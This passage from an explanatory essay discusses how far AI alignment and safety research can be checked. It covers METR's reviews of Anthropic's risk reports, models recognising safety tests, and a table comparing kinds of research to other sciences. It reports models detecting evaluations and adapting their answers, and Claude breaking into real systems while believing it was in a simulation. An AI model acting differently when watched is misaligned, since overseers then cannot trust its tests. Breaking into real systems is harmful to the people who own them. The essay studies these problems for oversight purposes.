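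Still, the critics and the optimists recommend very similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts research problems that specialists solved after a model's training ended, to see which kinds of AI assistance lead them to the known answers. This is almost the same as Carlsmith's string theory experiment. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in papers and a second team tries to catch them with an agent's help. These experiments would show which methods work when somebody knows the answer. People would then have to rely on those methods when nobody knows it, but they would have much better reasons to do so than they have now.

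### METR's review of a safety assessment

Anthropic publishes risk assessments of its own models, and outsiders have tried to check them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent summary for security specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

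One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its tests. These kinds of evidence may not be independent. If Anthropic's tests can't detect well-hidden misalignment, its good experience with earlier models is less reassuring too, because Anthropic presumably used similar tests to judge them.

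METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its review of this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither.

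Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

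The doubt about detection is the most serious of these. If Anthropic's methods would indicate a low risk even when the risk was high, the report is weak evidence, however carefully Anthropic wrote it. The limits on the models' abilities are better evidence, but only until the models improve, and developers plan to improve them every few months.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risk that AI systems will automate research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

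METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with more access, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions mean other experts can't repeat METR's check the way anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors.

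Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to do well on such benchmarks.

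Human judgement is also imperfect. According to the independent summary of the risk report, Anthropic failed to notice a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, and raised an earlier risk rating when it found out. An automated process could make some undetected errors and still match people, as long as it didn't make many more of them, or worse ones.

### Models that recognise a test

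Unlike yeast, which grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, a language model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators want. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Even small inconsistencies in simulated tools or data can reveal a test.

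The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the model behaves the same way outside the tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognises 960 of the tests and would behave well in those regardless, only the other 40 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. With 40 clean results, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Those 40 may also be atypical, since the tests a model doesn't recognise may be the ones that give it the least reason to misbehave.

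This is a pessimistic reading of the 96%. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may not behave any differently. It may also suspect a test in ordinary use, and then it couldn't reliably behave well only during tests. To find out how much the suspicion matters, researchers need to compare the model's behaviour with and without it. Anthropic's August assessment lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

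A model can also cause harm by mistaking the real world for a test. In Anthropic's four security incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and it broke into real systems. A model that has learned to expect tests may take risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

Medicine has a similar problem. Patients may feel better simply because they are in a trial, so researchers use placebos. Evaluators of AI models can try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, but models keep getting better at detecting the differences. Evaluators can also study what models do in real use, or look inside a model for signs that it is treating its input as a possible test.

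### Which science each kind of research resembles

Alignment research varies as much as the sciences do in how hard it is to check. The table matches seven kinds of alignment research with the scientific cases they most resemble.

| Alignment research | Similar case | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a model can misbehave | The Jacobian counterexample | Reproducing the behaviour | How often it happens in ordinary use |
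| Reducing a measured failure | AlphaEvolve's search for better programs | A score on tests the agents never saw | Loopholes, and failures with no benchmark |
| Proving that an algorithm has some property | The Yang–Mills theorem | A proof checker | Definitions that don't capture what people want |
| Explaining why a model behaves as it does | Adam's yeast genes and the A-Lab's crystals | Changing part of the model and observing the result | Explanations that nobody considered |
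| Predicting that a method will work on more capable models | Drugs that work on cells in a dish | Trying it on each new model | Problems that appear only in more capable models |
| Choosing which problems and dangers to study | Proposals judged by experts | Reading and argument | Errors that the readers share |
| Assessing a model's overall safety | Approving a drug without a trial in patients | Review by outsiders | Shared assumptions, and tests the model recognises |

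The first kind is the easiest to delegate. If an agent claims that a model will lie in a certain situation, people can set up that situation and check, so a false claim does little harm. If the agent reports no problem, that is much weaker evidence, because it may not have looked in the right place. Agents can also do much of the second kind, as the August study showed, but people have to keep building new tests. Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks need revising for each model because the tasks become too easy as models improve.

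Explanations of a model's behaviour can be tested much faster than explanations in biology. King's team had to purify proteins by hand to test Adam's conclusions, whereas a researcher can switch off part of a model in seconds and run it again. But faster tests wouldn't have prevented Adam's mistake about glutaminase, and an agent that studies models could also run thousands of experiments without ever generating the right explanation.

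The comparison with drugs is partly encouraging. Developers release new models every few months, so they can find out fairly quickly whether a method that worked on one model works on the next. Drug developers wait years for the equivalent result. However, repeated success on models that couldn't hide their misbehaviour is limited evidence that a method will work on the first model that can.

An overall safety assessment draws on all the other kinds of research, including those that are hardest to check. Drug regulators also combine many kinds of evidence, but they usually have a randomised trial that measured what happened to patients. For a model that might be dangerous, the equivalent of that trial is deployment, and the assessment has to be done before then.
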